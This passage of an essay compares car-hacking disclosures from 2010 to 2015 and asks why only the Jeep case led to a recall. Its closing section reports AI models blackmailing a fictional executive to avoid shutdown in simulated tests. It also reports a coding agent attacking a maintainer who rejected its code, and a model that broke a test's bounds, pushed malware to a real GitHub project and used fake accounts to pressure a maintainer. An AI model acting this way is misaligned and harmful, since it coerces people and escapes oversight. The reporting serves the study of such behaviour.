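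Attacks were already rare in 2011, when GM had not repaired its cars and most carmakers had barely begun to work on security, so better defences cannot be the whole explanation. Some writers nevertheless credit the research with keeping attacks rare. White wrote that it had helped to "put the brakes on automobile cyberattacks". Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since an intruder could leave little or no trace.

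The low number of attacks suggests that naming the Impala would have been less dangerous than the researchers could have known. The Jeep is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Miller and Valasek published their code and messages only after Sprint had blocked the port and FCA had released its update. By then, the attack no longer worked at long range. Nobody has published equally complete instructions for a car that its maker could not yet repair.

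### What Savage and Koscher thought later

Karl Koscher came to regret how long GM had been able to take and concluded that researchers have to go public. Stefan Savage put more weight on what the private approach had achieved. In SC Magazine's *‘Father of Car Hacking’ awarded for research*, he recalled presenting the findings to the Department of Transportation in 2010. The magazine reported that he and carmakers had then worked to remove or reduce vulnerabilities in millions of cars. In January 2016, Savage told The Register that 18 seconds of a doctored song had been enough to insert the attack code. UC San Diego reported that the industry had dealt with that particular flaw by then.

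Savage also saw benefits in the Jeep's publicity. He told SC Magazine that the recall had helped speed up the adoption of remote updates. In a conference talk, *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities*, Savage (2016) discussed how different approaches to disclosure had helped drive the response from industry and government. He seems to have thought that private and public disclosure had each contributed something, whereas Koscher drew his lesson from the one repair that private notice had not sped up.

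Savage expected that cars, like personal computers, would probably always have flaws, and thought the important question was whether manufacturers could deal with them reasonably well. GM could not do so in 2011. Naming the Impala would not have changed that, but GM's customers would have known to ask why the company couldn't deal with the flaws.

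## The conference papers and the highway film: audiences and visible danger

The university teams presented their work at research conferences, whereas Miller and Valasek gave theirs to a magazine, with an accompanying film. Carmakers and the public still heard about the earlier results, because newspapers, technology sites and the car industry's trade press reported on them. The New York Times covered each paper's findings before its conference took place.

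### What readers learned in 2010

The New York Times' *Cars' Computer Systems Called at Risk to Hackers* (2010) appeared on 13 May, six days before the team's talk in Oakland. A news item with the same title from the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2010) lists nine other outlets that covered the paper, including New Scientist, Popular Science and the news agency UPI. An article in Dark Reading (2010) strongly recommended the paper to anyone interested in computer security and suggested that carmakers might be repeating the computer industry's mistakes.

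Car industry insiders told WardsAuto, a trade magazine, that the paper accurately assessed how vulnerable vehicles were. Chris Preuss, the president of GM's OnStar business, agreed that "wherever there is a computer, there is a threat". The magazine's readers could not have known that the team had broken into one of OnStar's units.

The result received press coverage despite its academic venue, but the coverage had gaps, mostly because of omissions in the team's paper. The New York Times reported that the researchers could "remotely control braking", but did not explain that they had done so through a laptop plugged into the car. It also said they had not addressed what defences cars might have against remote access, though their paper mentioned a remote break-in without giving details.

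The coverage also gave owners nothing to do. The New York Times could not name the car and reported only that the researchers thought it representative of most cars. Discover Magazine's *Forget Car-Jacking* quoted a BusinessWeek report saying that Savage and Kohno considered the real-world risk of their attacks "extremely low". Owners who trusted the researchers therefore had good reason not to call their dealer.

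The same Discover article described a cruder attack that had already happened. In Austin, Texas, a man fired by a car dealership broke into the system it used to pester customers who were behind on their payments. About 100 people's cars would not start or would not stop honking. He had misused equipment that worked as the dealer intended, so the case revealed little about the security of the cars' own computers, but it showed that somebody might attack cars remotely out of spite.

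The research also had to compete with a bigger story, Toyota's safety crisis that spring. Many people suspected that Toyota's software was making cars accelerate by themselves. The New York Times had to explain that the university teams were studying deliberate attacks, not the safety of computerised cars in general. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog as *Automobile Security Analysis* (2010), several readers soon argued about whether Toyota's drivers had simply failed to brake.

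### The brake-line objection

The objection that an attacker would need physical access to the car appeared within a day of the first reports. Engadget's *Hackers can remotely disable your car's brakes, create sensationalist headlines* (2010) proposed keeping hackers out of your car and watching for unfamiliar laptops in the footwell. Hale (2010), in *Onboard Computers Subject to Attack*, thought a driver would notice a laptop connected to the dashboard, though she could imagine a wireless device in its place. Rik Ferguson, an analyst at the security company Trend Micro, expected an attacker would have to be a burglar or a mechanic. The Register updated its report to highlight a reader's view that the research was a non-story, according to the blog post *auto hacking has your car been pwned* (2010).

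Readers objected more bluntly that someone with physical access could do harm without hacking anything. *Hacking Automotive Systems* (alphadogg, 2010) summarised the research for Slashdot, a technology discussion site, and one of the first comments was that anybody who climbed under a parked car could cut its brake lines, "computer or no computer". On Schneier's blog, a reader pointed out that someone with access to your sandwich could poison it. The same reader complained that the Oakland conference specialised in "ridiculous sci-fi attack scenarios", so for at least one specialist the academic venue counted against the paper.

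The objection combines two claims. One is that an attacker will rarely get inside a car. The other is that an attacker who does gains nothing by using a computer, because simpler sabotage works just as well.

Other readers answered the second claim the same day. A driver whose brake lines are cut will probably notice before leaving the parking space, since most drivers press the pedal to put the car into gear. An attacker with a hidden device can wait until the car is approaching a junction. One Slashdot reader observed that bodyguards inspect a politician's car for cut lines and explosives but would not find altered software. A reader of Schneier's blog thought investigators would most likely blame the manufacturer, and that nobody would believe the company if it blamed a hacker.

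The team's experiments supported these replies. The researchers had chosen the moment of each attack on the runway and shown that their code could erase itself afterwards. Cutting a brake line offers neither advantage. So the second claim was wrong even for an attacker who had to get into the car, though it was the part of the objection that people found funniest and repeated most.

Only a remote attack could fully answer the first claim. In 2011 the team conceded the objection, although it could have pointed to the timing and the missing evidence. Checkoway and colleagues cited examples of the criticism from the BBC, Popular Science and The Register, so press coverage of the first paper helped determine what the second paper investigated.

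Some Slashdot readers raised a different objection. They did not want the problem fixed, because they repaired or modified their own cars through the diagnostic port and expected manufacturers to use security as an excuse to lock them out. They saw the drawbacks of better security as certain and the attack as hypothetical. One reader had fitted remote starters to three ordinary cars for less than $100 each in parts. The same reader's 1999 Mercedes had an encrypted key, and a compatible starter took twelve years to reach the market and cost $1,000.

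### The telephone attack in the newspapers

The objection went unanswered in public for ten months. In early March 2011, five months before presenting the second paper, the team described its remote attacks to the National Academies committee on unintended acceleration, and the New York Times reported them on 9 March. Markoff (2011) wrote in *Researchers Show How a Car’s Electronics Can Be Taken Over Remotely* that a hacker with "a modest amount of expertise" could take over a car's engine from a distance, work its brakes and locks, track it and listen to the people inside.

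The remote attack therefore reached a national newspaper before it reached an academic audience, but readers still could not tell whether it concerned them. Scientific American's *Highway Robbery* reported that the researchers would not name the brand and were careful to point out that their success took years of experiments and did not make cars suddenly vulnerable.

The same article shows how easily companies could respond when nobody had named any of them. A Ford director described the firewall in the company's Sync system and its separate network for vehicle controls. OnStar's director of public affairs said its phone app never communicated directly with a car, because OnStar's network checked the user's PIN first. That may have been true, but the telephone attack went through the telematics unit, not the app.

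Specialists were also still unsure how much the risk mattered. *Hacking Cars*, a 2011 news feature in the computer scientists' magazine Communications of the ACM, reported that carmakers were trying to work out whether the flaws meaningfully endangered ordinary drivers. It also described how Kevin Finisterre, a security consultant working for a city, had reached a police cruiser's computer over the internet and watched live video from it while an officer responded to an incident. Wenyuan Xu, of the University of South Carolina, had tracked cars through their tyre-pressure sensors from up to 40 metres away. Finisterre and Xu both thought that most drivers faced little risk for now. Kohno said that at least some major companies were "now very aware" of the problem and working hard on it.

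One official body, the National Academies, took the research seriously early on, without a film or a named car. Reviewing how regulators had investigated Toyota, it found it "not evident" that carmakers had separated entertainment and safety systems well enough to withstand hackers, according to Newsday's *worries about car computer hacking*. But the Academies advise the government and could only recommend action, and Newsday still called the risk hypothetical.

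By then the brake-line objection had become the standard response to car hacking. Toyota used a version of it in 2013, two years after the telephone attack. In the introduction to their 2015 Jeep paper, Valasek and Miller recalled the "widespread criticism" since 2010 that an attacker needed close physical access. If the university teams had held the 2010 paper until they could publish the complete remote attack, critics would have had to respond to both at once.

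The order of publication was probably only part of the reason. Miller and Valasek themselves revived the objection in 2013 by plugging laptops into the Ford and the Toyota. The objection also appealed to people because it was short and needed no technical knowledge, whereas the answer was long and technical.

### The drive in St Louis

Andy Greenberg, a writer for WIRED, drove the Jeep on a St Louis highway while Miller and Valasek sent it commands from about ten miles away. They had told him to drive onto the highway and not to panic, but had not told him what they would do. According to the PBS News Hour, which interviewed him the day after his article appeared, they began with the air vents, the windshield wipers and the music, which he could not turn down. Then they cut the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed to a halt as cars and trucks passed at speed.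 Greenberg told the programme that he had been shocked, and that the researchers had not known the road would have no shoulder there.

The brakes failed later and somewhere else, so the film showed two separate failures. Greenberg described losing the brakes "just as you're parking in front of a ditch", which fits the fact that the brake command did not work on the Jeep above a few miles an hour.

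News reports tended to merge or enlarge them. The PBS presenter said the researchers had killed the engine, although Greenberg said in the same broadcast that they had cut the transmission. Miller later used the same shorthand in Decipher's *Hacker History*, saying they had "killed his engine essentially". Scientific American wrote that the Jeep had ended up in a ditch "alongside the highway". A viewer could easily have believed that a stranger could disable a Jeep's brakes at 70 mph, which Miller and Valasek had not shown.

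### Two drivers who lost control

The university team's runway test was technically more alarming than the Jeep demonstration. Security Magazine's *With Computers in Cars, Can the Hackers be Far Behind* (2010) dates the test to late 2009. The car's brakes failed at up to 40 mph while a researcher drove it on an empty runway. Greenberg lost only the use of the accelerator, but he was in front of a truck, and most of the danger came from the traffic.

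The team also filmed its test, but the film made little impression in 2010. A reader of Schneier's blog who called the paper great had not found the film, and wrote that he "would love to see some video" of the runway tests. Engadget covered the test in one sentence.

The Jeep film was also easier to understand. Viewers could see that the attackers were not in the car, which answered the brake-line objection without any argument. In *Your car isn't safe from hackers. Here's why*, published in Fortune on the day of the article, Hackett (2015) contrasted this with 2013, when the same pair had needed computers plugged into the dashboard.

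On PBS, Greenberg also advised everyone with a Uconnect system to download Chrysler's update, which the company had released "very quietly" the week before. The university researchers could offer no such advice in 2010. Greenberg's advice may have mattered to owners as much as how frightening the film was.

Two other filmed demonstrations suggest that footage of a journalist losing control of a car was not enough to bring about a recall. Greenberg had also driven for Miller and Valasek in 2013, while they sat in the back seat with their laptops, and no recall followed. In February 2015, five months before the Jeep article, *60 Minutes* showed a national television audience DARPA taking over the Chevrolet Impala remotely through OnStar, and GM did not recall the car. By then GM had begun sending out its repair, so there was less to demand of it than of Fiat Chrysler in July.

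### Experiments on vivid messages

*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), by Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, reviewed experiments on whether vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones. The experiments compared concrete with abstract language, or added pictures or video to a message, and most found no difference in people's judgements. The main exception was that individual case histories often had more influence than statistics. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more outside the laboratory, where messages compete for attention, than in experiments, where people read whatever they are given.

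Later research on charity seemed to show that people give much more when presented with a single victim. For *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People gave $2.38 on average after seeing a photograph and short description of one seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after receiving both. Adding the statistics appeared to weaken the effect of the girl's story.

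Later research has found the effect to be weak or absent. In *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between presenting an identified victim and people's willingness to help. This accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in how people respond. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 research with about 1,000 people and found no sign that the identified victim attracted more money.

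These results count against the simple theory that the Jeep film worked because watching one frightened driver is more persuasive than reading a paper. They count less against the theory that the film drew attention. The university papers had competed with Toyota's troubles and other newspaper stories, and readers who did notice them could forget them. Most of the owners who reported suspected hacking to NHTSA did so after the Jeep article, which at least shows that they had heard of it.

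The experiments also do not apply directly to the Jeep recall, because they measured the opinions and donations of individuals, while the recall depended on a company and a regulator. Fiat Chrysler's executives did not have to find the film persuasive themselves, as long as they expected that customers, senators or NHTSA would. No experiment has tested whether a film changes a company's behaviour in this indirect way. The Jeep case cannot show whether this happened, because the film arrived together with a named car, an imminent conference talk and a regulator's request.

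### The risk to other drivers

Many people thought the drive was reckless. Hackett (2015) collected the reactions in *Wired Jeep hack* a day after the article appeared. The news site Fusion called it "a really, really dumb stunt" that could have killed bystanders. A security researcher told Forbes that the profession should not condone such behaviour, and one viewer apparently called the police. Another critic, from St Louis, considered the highway one of the most dangerous in the city.

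Miller said in the film that they had done it "in as safe a way as we could". That is hard to accept, since they had not checked whether the road had a shoulder. Hackett suggested a deserted parking lot or a test track. When PBS asked Greenberg whether a freeway had been the smartest choice, he partly agreed with the criticism and said that all three might have picked a closed course if they had known how the drive would go. The university team had used a closed course six years earlier, and its test was no less informative.

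Others defended the drive. A colleague of Hackett's at Fortune called it "awesome, ballsy, important journalism". Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued that on any rational measure the risk was small and the benefits very large. Greenberg said in his own defence that nobody had been hurt, and that it was important to show how frightening such an attack could be.

Graham's argument is reasonable if the alternative to the drive was no demonstration at all. Hundreds of thousands of vehicles were open to attack, and a few minutes of danger on one road may well have been worth a faster repair. But the researchers could have filmed the same attack on a closed course, where the transmission would also have failed and viewers would have learned just as much about the Jeep. The highway added only fear, and the drivers behind Greenberg had not agreed to take part. Using it was justified only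 if that fear sped up the repair or the recall, and there is no good evidence that it did.

Hackett also worried that the argument over the stunt would distract people from the flaw. He objected that Fiat Chrysler had announced no recall and was leaving owners to install the update from a memory stick or visit a mechanic. The company decided on a recall the next day, so the controversy did not stop the message from reaching the people who had to act on it.

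## Other explanations: repair, regulatory pressure and timing

By July 2015 the car industry had changed in ways unrelated to how researchers presented their findings. FCA had a repair ready for the Jeep, whereas General Motors had none for its OnStar flaw in 2011. NHTSA was about to fine FCA a record amount over other defects. More cars had cellular connections, and carmakers had been hearing about hacking for five years. Any of these changes might have sped up FCA's response even if Miller and Valasek had published a dry paper about an unnamed car.

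### A repair before the headlines

FCA could not repair the Jeep's radio by itself because Harman had built it. FCA had to wait for Harman to fix the software and then probably had to test the fix, as Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, pointed out in a review of that summer's security conferences. No carmaker could have done this in the three days between the article and the recall. FCA had a repair ready because its supplier had begun work in January 2014. FCA US closed the open port in new vehicles in July 2014 and added protections against short-range attacks in January and July 2015. The update for older vehicles combined these changes, so part of it had already been in use for a year.

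GM had no such head start. Krisher (2013), in *Hackers find weaknesses in car computer systems*, reported for the Associated Press that GM's engineers dismissed the university teams' work at first but moved quickly to close the holes once they read the teams' report. Krisher's source was one unnamed person who knew about the research. When the article appeared, GM was still more than a year away from sending out its repair. If the account is right, the engineers were willing to fix the cars but had no good way to reach them, which would explain the delay better than indifference does.

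But the lack of a repair doesn't explain why GM's customers heard nothing. A manufacturer must report a defect within five days of when it knew or should have known of it, even if it has no remedy yet. NHTSA evidently saw a need to reinforce this with FCA. In a settlement over other recalls, reproduced in Fiat Chrysler Automobiles' *FCA US reaches consensual resolution of NHTSA investigation on 23 recall campaigns* (2015), FCA promised not to postpone meetings about possible recalls on the grounds that it had not yet found a remedy.

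The finished update also made the Jeep recall easy to accept. FCA had already planned to offer owners the same software, so the recall added little work beyond mailing USB drives and reporting to the government. In 2011 GM would have had to tell millions of owners about a danger it could not remove, and a company has much more reason to resist a recall like that.

The repair was ready, but many owners did not get it quickly. FCA US reported on 26 October 2015, three months after the recall, that 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles (38%) had been repaired. The share had reached 68% by late January. Until their vehicles were repaired, owners depended on Sprint's block for protection against long-range attacks.

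Tadayoshi Kohno told Fox News that a vulnerable car is like a castle with a hole in its wall. The defenders can mend the wall or dig more moats around it, and he recommended doing both. In the Jeep case, Sprint blocked the attack on its network within days, while fixing the vehicles themselves took more than a million separate repairs. GM had also tried a network block first, asking Verizon to restrict OnStar's connections in 2011, but it failed. Much of the difference in speed between GM and Fiat Chrysler was therefore due to whether the network block worked.

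### Cars and warnings after 2010

The growth of connected cars cannot explain why GM's flaw drew a weaker response than the Jeep's, because millions of GM cars already had the vulnerable equipment in 2011, compared with the 1.4 million vehicles that FCA recalled. Connectivity was growing because carmakers wanted to set their products apart and earn new revenue, as Hackaday noted, and because European rules were going to require a cellular connection in new cars so that they could report crashes.

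The growing trade in connected equipment gave NHTSA a wider problem to consider. Harman, which made the Jeep's radio, also supplied Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and others. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the Jeep recall, it planned to ask Harman whether the company had sold similar units for other vehicles. The university teams had suspected an industry-wide problem but had not identified a supplier for NHTSA to question.

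Five years of warnings had also changed NHTSA and FCA. In 2010 NHTSA employed nobody with expertise in computer security, but when FCA first called the agency about the radio, on 15 July 2015, some of NHTSA's research staff joined the call along with its defect investigators. At FCA, the penetration test that found the open port took place five months after Miller and Valasek's 2013 demonstration, though the company's chronology gives no reason for the test. To the extent that the university papers helped bring about NHTSA's research division, they also helped prepare the agency to understand the Jeep report, so the passage of time is not a separate explanation from the papers.

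At a hacking conference after the recall, a Hackaday writer talked to FCA employees who still called the Jeep's system "airgapped", meaning that nothing connected the processor on the cellular network to the one on the car's internal network. In fact, a data line joined the two, and the first processor could use it to replace the second's software. These employees had five years of published research to draw on, as well as their own company's recall. If they were typical, the accumulated warnings had prepared FCA less than they had prepared NHTSA.

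### General Motors' ignition switches

In February 2014 GM began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position. This could shut down the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and airbags. By June 2015 the recalls covered 8.7 million US vehicles, and investigators had linked the switches to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts*, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

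In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million, then the largest penalty the law allowed, for failing to report the defect on time. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) said the settlement put "all manufacturers on notice". In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, called the evidence behind GM's failure "deeply disturbing".

NHTSA had failed too, having reviewed the airbag data in 2007 and 2010 and decided both times that it could not justify a formal investigation. The inspector general testified to a Senate committee about the agency's oversight on 23 June 2015, four weeks before the Jeep article (Scovel 2015, *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*). NHTSA officials had just heard their agency criticised for ignoring a deadly defect, so they had good reason not to dismiss a report that strangers could disable a Jeep's brakes.

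Recalls had meanwhile become much more common. Insurance Journal's *2014 One of Worst Years Ever for Vehicle Safety* (2015) counted 63.9 million recalled vehicles in 2014, about twice the previous record of 30.8 million, set in 2004. According to Fortune (2016), NHTSA later gave a lower figure of 50.99 million for 2014 and a slightly higher one of 51.26 million for 2015. The Jeep recall made up less than 3% of the 2015 total. Agreeing to a recall in 2015 attracted less attention than it would have in 2011, and refusing was riskier.

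This makes the two years hard to compare, but NHTSA was also under pressure in 2010, when Toyota's safety crisis was at its height. The agency still did not ask GM for a recall over OnStar. A safety scandal may make a regulator more willing to act, but in 2010 NHTSA lacked the staff to judge a computer attack.

### The penalty Fiat Chrysler was about to pay

FCA's own trouble with NHTSA was more immediate. On 18 May 2015 the government announced a public hearing into whether the company had mishandled 20 recalls (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT Announces Fiat Chrysler Public Hearing and Issues Special Order*, 2015). By the hearing on 2 July the number had grown to 23, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Officials described owners who had not heard about recalls, had waited a long time for parts, or had received repairs that did not fix the problem. Mark Rosekind, NHTSA's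 new head, said FCA would face sanctions once public comments closed on 17 July (Los Angeles Times, *Top U.S. auto safety regulator says Chrysler to face sanctions*, 2015).

FCA held its second call with NHTSA about the Jeep's radio on the same day, 17 July. NHTSA asked for a recall the following Tuesday. FCA announced the recall on Friday 24 July, and its chief executive signed a settlement of the other matter that day. The settlement has 64 numbered paragraphs and three attachments, so the two sides were almost certainly already negotiating it when NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall. Otto Matheke, one of the NHTSA lawyers who signed the settlement, also approved the inquiry into the Jeep recall that the agency opened on 24 July.

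In the settlement, FCA admitted breaking the law and accepted a $105 million penalty, the largest in NHTSA's history. It agreed to pay $70 million in cash, spend $20 million on improving recalls, and pay the other $15 million if it broke the agreement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015) also announced three years of oversight by an independent monitor. In *NHTSA Enforcement Action*, Transportation Secretary Foxx (2015) said he had wanted to make NHTSA "a much more muscular agency".

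Some of the terms related directly to how FCA had first handled the Jeep. The company had to meet NHTSA every month for a year to discuss its new technical service bulletins, the kind of notice it had used to release the Jeep update on 16 July. If it chose a bulletin over a recall, it would have to explain that choice to the regulator in person.

The rule on late reporting may explain why FCA recalled the vehicles while denying that they had a defect. If FCA had called the open port a safety defect, NHTSA could have asked why the company had not reported it eighteen months earlier, and FCA was then admitting to late notices in other recalls. A recall without an admitted defect could satisfy the agency without inviting a second penalty. FCA did not give this reason; according to its chronology, a company committee acted "in cooperation with NHTSA and as an abundance of caution".

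The pending penalty best explains why FCA agreed within two days to a recall it considered unnecessary. The evidence for this consists only of dates and motives, though, because the Jeep's radio was not covered by any of the 23 recalls in dispute. The pressure alone also did not produce a recall. On 14 July, twelve days after the hearing and after Rosekind had promised sanctions, FCA's committee approved a voluntary update, which FCA chose not to call a recall until NHTSA asked.

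It is less clear why NHTSA asked for a recall when it did. Only one full working day passed between the second call and the request, so the agency may have needed that time to consider what FCA had told it. It might have asked that week even without the researchers' report or the magazine article.

### Ford and Toyota in 2013

Miller and Valasek's 2013 demonstration had most of what later made the Jeep demonstration famous. They named the cars, a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. Smithsonian Magazine's *Hackers Can Take Over Your Car* recounted that Andy Greenberg, then a writer for Forbes, drove both, and Forbes published a video. The pair said they could make the Prius brake suddenly at 80 mph, accelerate, or jerk its steering wheel, according to The Herald. They could also disable the Escape's brakes at low speed.

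The demonstration had a large audience. The Forbes article had 294,057 views two days after it appeared, when Mercier (2013) sent it to a group working on web standards for cars. NBC's *Today* show also covered the attacks, as did NPR, in KALW's *With Smarter Cars, The Doors Are Open To Hacking Dangers* (2013).

Miller and Valasek had also tried to share their findings with Ford and Toyota before going public. Both companies told NPR that they took the research seriously but believed their cars were safe, since a driver would notice if somebody wired in a computer. Ford described the attack to *Today* as "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" and said it posed no risk to customers. Toyota said an attacker would have to take apart part of the instrument panel. It also told the Associated Press that its computers could recognise and reject rogue commands, although the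 pair had just shown a Prius acting on such commands.

Other security researchers were unimpressed by these replies. Don Bailey, who had hacked cars over the cellular network, told NPR he was "very disappointed". In Malwarebytes' *More on Subverting Automotive Computing Systems* (2013), Jean Taggart pointed out that the university teams had already shown a remote attack in 2011. In *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2014), Valasek and Miller took remote entry as established and examined what an attacker could do afterwards.

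This division of labour made sense to researchers, but it gave carmakers a defence. The remote attack was on a car that nobody had officially named, and the attacks on named cars needed a cable. Ford and Toyota could truthfully say that nobody had shown a remote attack on their cars, even though the two lines of research together suggested that one was probably possible.

A named car and a frightening film did not bring about a recall in 2013, even with the same researchers and journalist as in 2015. Miller thought the lack of a remote attack made all the difference, but Ford and Toyota also had no simple repair to offer. The forged messages exploited the basic design of the CAN bus, which no software update could easily change. According to International Business Times' *Car Hacking White Paper Released By DARPA-Funded Researchers*, the researchers proposed a partial defence in which a car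 would watch for messages that arrived unusually often, or for diagnostic messages outside a workshop. Adding this to existing cars would have been a much bigger job than closing an open port. Neither company mentioned the difficulty of a repair, but companies that were calling their cars safe had little reason to mention it.

### BMW, OnStar and an insurance device in 2015

In early 2015 BMW announced a flaw in ConnectedDrive, its telematics system, that could let someone unlock a car remotely and operate its climate control and entertainment. Fox News reported that the company fixed 2.2 million vehicles with an over-the-air update rather than a recall. This repair did not require a filmed demonstration of a car in danger. However, the flaw did not reach the brakes or the steering, so regulators had a weaker case for a recall than they had with the Jeep. BMW could also repair its cars without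 asking owners to do anything, and announcing a problem does a company less harm when it can announce the solution at the same time.

A few days later, *60 Minutes* showed the attack on the Chevrolet Impala. The reporter Lesley Stahl was driving when the researchers turned on the windshield washers, honked the horn and disabled the brakes. John Launchbury, an official at DARPA, told Fox News that the researchers had attacked an unmodified system over a public cellular network. The programme had filmed the demonstration only weeks earlier, so at least one Impala was still vulnerable four years after the university teams had described the attack.

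GM said at the time that "a solution" had been found but would not say whether the company had put it in place. When Fox News asked again after the Jeep recall, a spokeswoman said GM had addressed the flaws and was still doing so, but declined to give details for competitive and security reasons. Fox News searched the service bulletins for the 2009 Impala and found none about the problem. Chevrolet had sold more than 150,000 Impalas from that model year.

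In September 2013 two unnamed people told the Associated Press that the university teams' car came from GM and that the researchers had broken into OnStar. GM would not comment on the research and said that it took security seriously. GM's refusal is some evidence that naming the company in 2011 would not have been enough to make it talk. The evidence is weak because the disclosure came towards the end of a story about Ford and Toyota, relied on anonymous sources and did not identify the model.

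The broadcast is a better test, and most explanations of the Jeep recall would wrongly predict a recall after it. It showed a remote attack on an identifiable car, with a reporter at the wheel who could not brake. The regulatory climate was much the same as in July, and GM had signed its own settlement with NHTSA only nine months before, yet there was no recall. One difference is that GM was already sending its repair by radio, so its customers did not have to do anything, while FCA needed each owner to plug in a USB drive or visit a dealer. Another is that nobody was about to publish instructions for attacking an Impala. NHTSA had also known about GM's flaw since 2010, and a recall in 2015 would have raised the question of why it had waited.

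In August 2015 the university researchers reported an attack on a different kind of product, a cellular device that the insurer Metromile gave drivers to plug into the diagnostic port. Ian Foster, Karl Koscher, Stefan Savage and Andrew Prudhomme could disable a Corvette's brakes at up to 5 mph by sending the device text messages. This time they named both Metromile and the device's manufacturer, Mobile Devices. According to UC San Diego's *Fast and Vulnerable* (2015), Savage called Metromile "super responsive" and said the insurer had told the team that it had updated all its units over the air.

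The researchers presented this work at an academic workshop, so an academic venue did not prevent a fast response when they named the product and the company could update it remotely. The timing helped, since the Jeep had been in the news for three weeks and the device made international headlines. Metromile also had an easier task than a carmaker, because it was updating its own accessory and not the car's control units. This evidence covers only one of the companies that used the device. Mobile Devices also issued an update, but Savage said it fixed only some of the flaws.

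### Six cases side by side

| Case | Remote? | Product named? | Danger shown | Repair ready? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University teams, 2010–2011 | Yes, in 2011 | No | Brakes disabled on a runway, filmed | No | Slow private repair; no recall |
| Ford and Toyota, 2013 | No | Yes | Journalist driving, filmed | No | Both companies called their cars safe; no recall |
| BMW, early 2015 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes, over the air | Update for 2.2 million cars; no recall |
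| *60 Minutes*, February 2015 | Yes | Yes | Journalist driving, filmed | Yes, already being sent | GM gave few details; no recall |
| Jeep, July 2015 | Yes | Yes | Journalist driving, filmed | Yes, by USB drive or at a dealer | Recall of 1.4 million vehicles |
| Insurance device, August 2015 | Yes | Yes | Brakes disabled at 5 mph or less | Yes, over the air | Insurer said it had updated every unit |

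The Jeep and the televised Impala match in the first four columns, apart from how the repair reached the car, but only the Jeep led to a recall. So a remote attack, a named product, a film and a repair were not enough together to cause one. The pending penalty, the planned publication and the need for owners to install the update themselves all set the Jeep apart from the Impala. With only one recall, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

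Repairs are easier to explain than the recall. In all four cases from 2015, the company had a repair available, and in three of them it promptly told the public so. In the two earlier cases there was no repair, and the companies either kept quiet or denied any danger. This fits the idea that companies speak openly about a flaw once they can fix it. But every case with a repair ready comes from 2015, so the industry may instead have become more responsive by then.

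The table has no remote attack on the brakes or steering of a named car whose maker had no repair. That would be the most useful kind of case, because it would show whether public pressure can produce a repair or only speed up the release of one that is nearly finished. The university teams' attack would have been one if they had identified the Impala in 2011. Samy Kamkar came fairly close in 2015 with a device that intercepted the digital keys to GM's OnStar phone app. Fox News reported the attack while GM was still working on a fix. But the device had to be in or on the car, it gave access only to functions such as unlocking and starting, and GM could repair the app within days.

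All six cases are also known because somebody publicised them. If a carmaker fixes a flaw after a private report and tells nobody, the case can't be included in the table. FCA did something similar in July 2014, when it closed the Jeep's open port in new vehicles after a private test. Outsiders learned of the fix a year later only because the recall required FCA to file a chronology. If other companies have made similar repairs without a recall, private warnings have worked more often than the famous cases suggest.

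## How findings of AI misbehaviour are presented

Researchers who catch an AI system deceiving people or ignoring its instructions face some of the same choices as the car researchers, including whether to name the model, whether to test it on invented or real people, and whether to publish before anyone has a fix. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the questions of whether computer security's disclosure norms would extend to AI and what "patching" an AI system would mean. Both questions were still open in 2026, when several models attacked real organisations during tests.

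### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email in simulated offices. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the company's messages that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

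Anthropic named every model, including its own, and released its code so that others could repeat the tests, so it disclosed about as much as Miller and Valasek had about the Jeep. But the executive was fictional, and the researchers had designed the scenario to give the model few other ways to avoid shutdown. They also wrote that they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

A similar case soon occurred outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous coding agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic (2026) described the incident in a follow-up study, but the study's own experiments were again simulations, this time with models from six developers.

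### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which AISI ran 122 times using seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

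In the worst run, Mythos 5 first failed to solve the exercise within the rules. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model searched GitHub for a project whose software it believed the machine downloaded, and found one whose developers had no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

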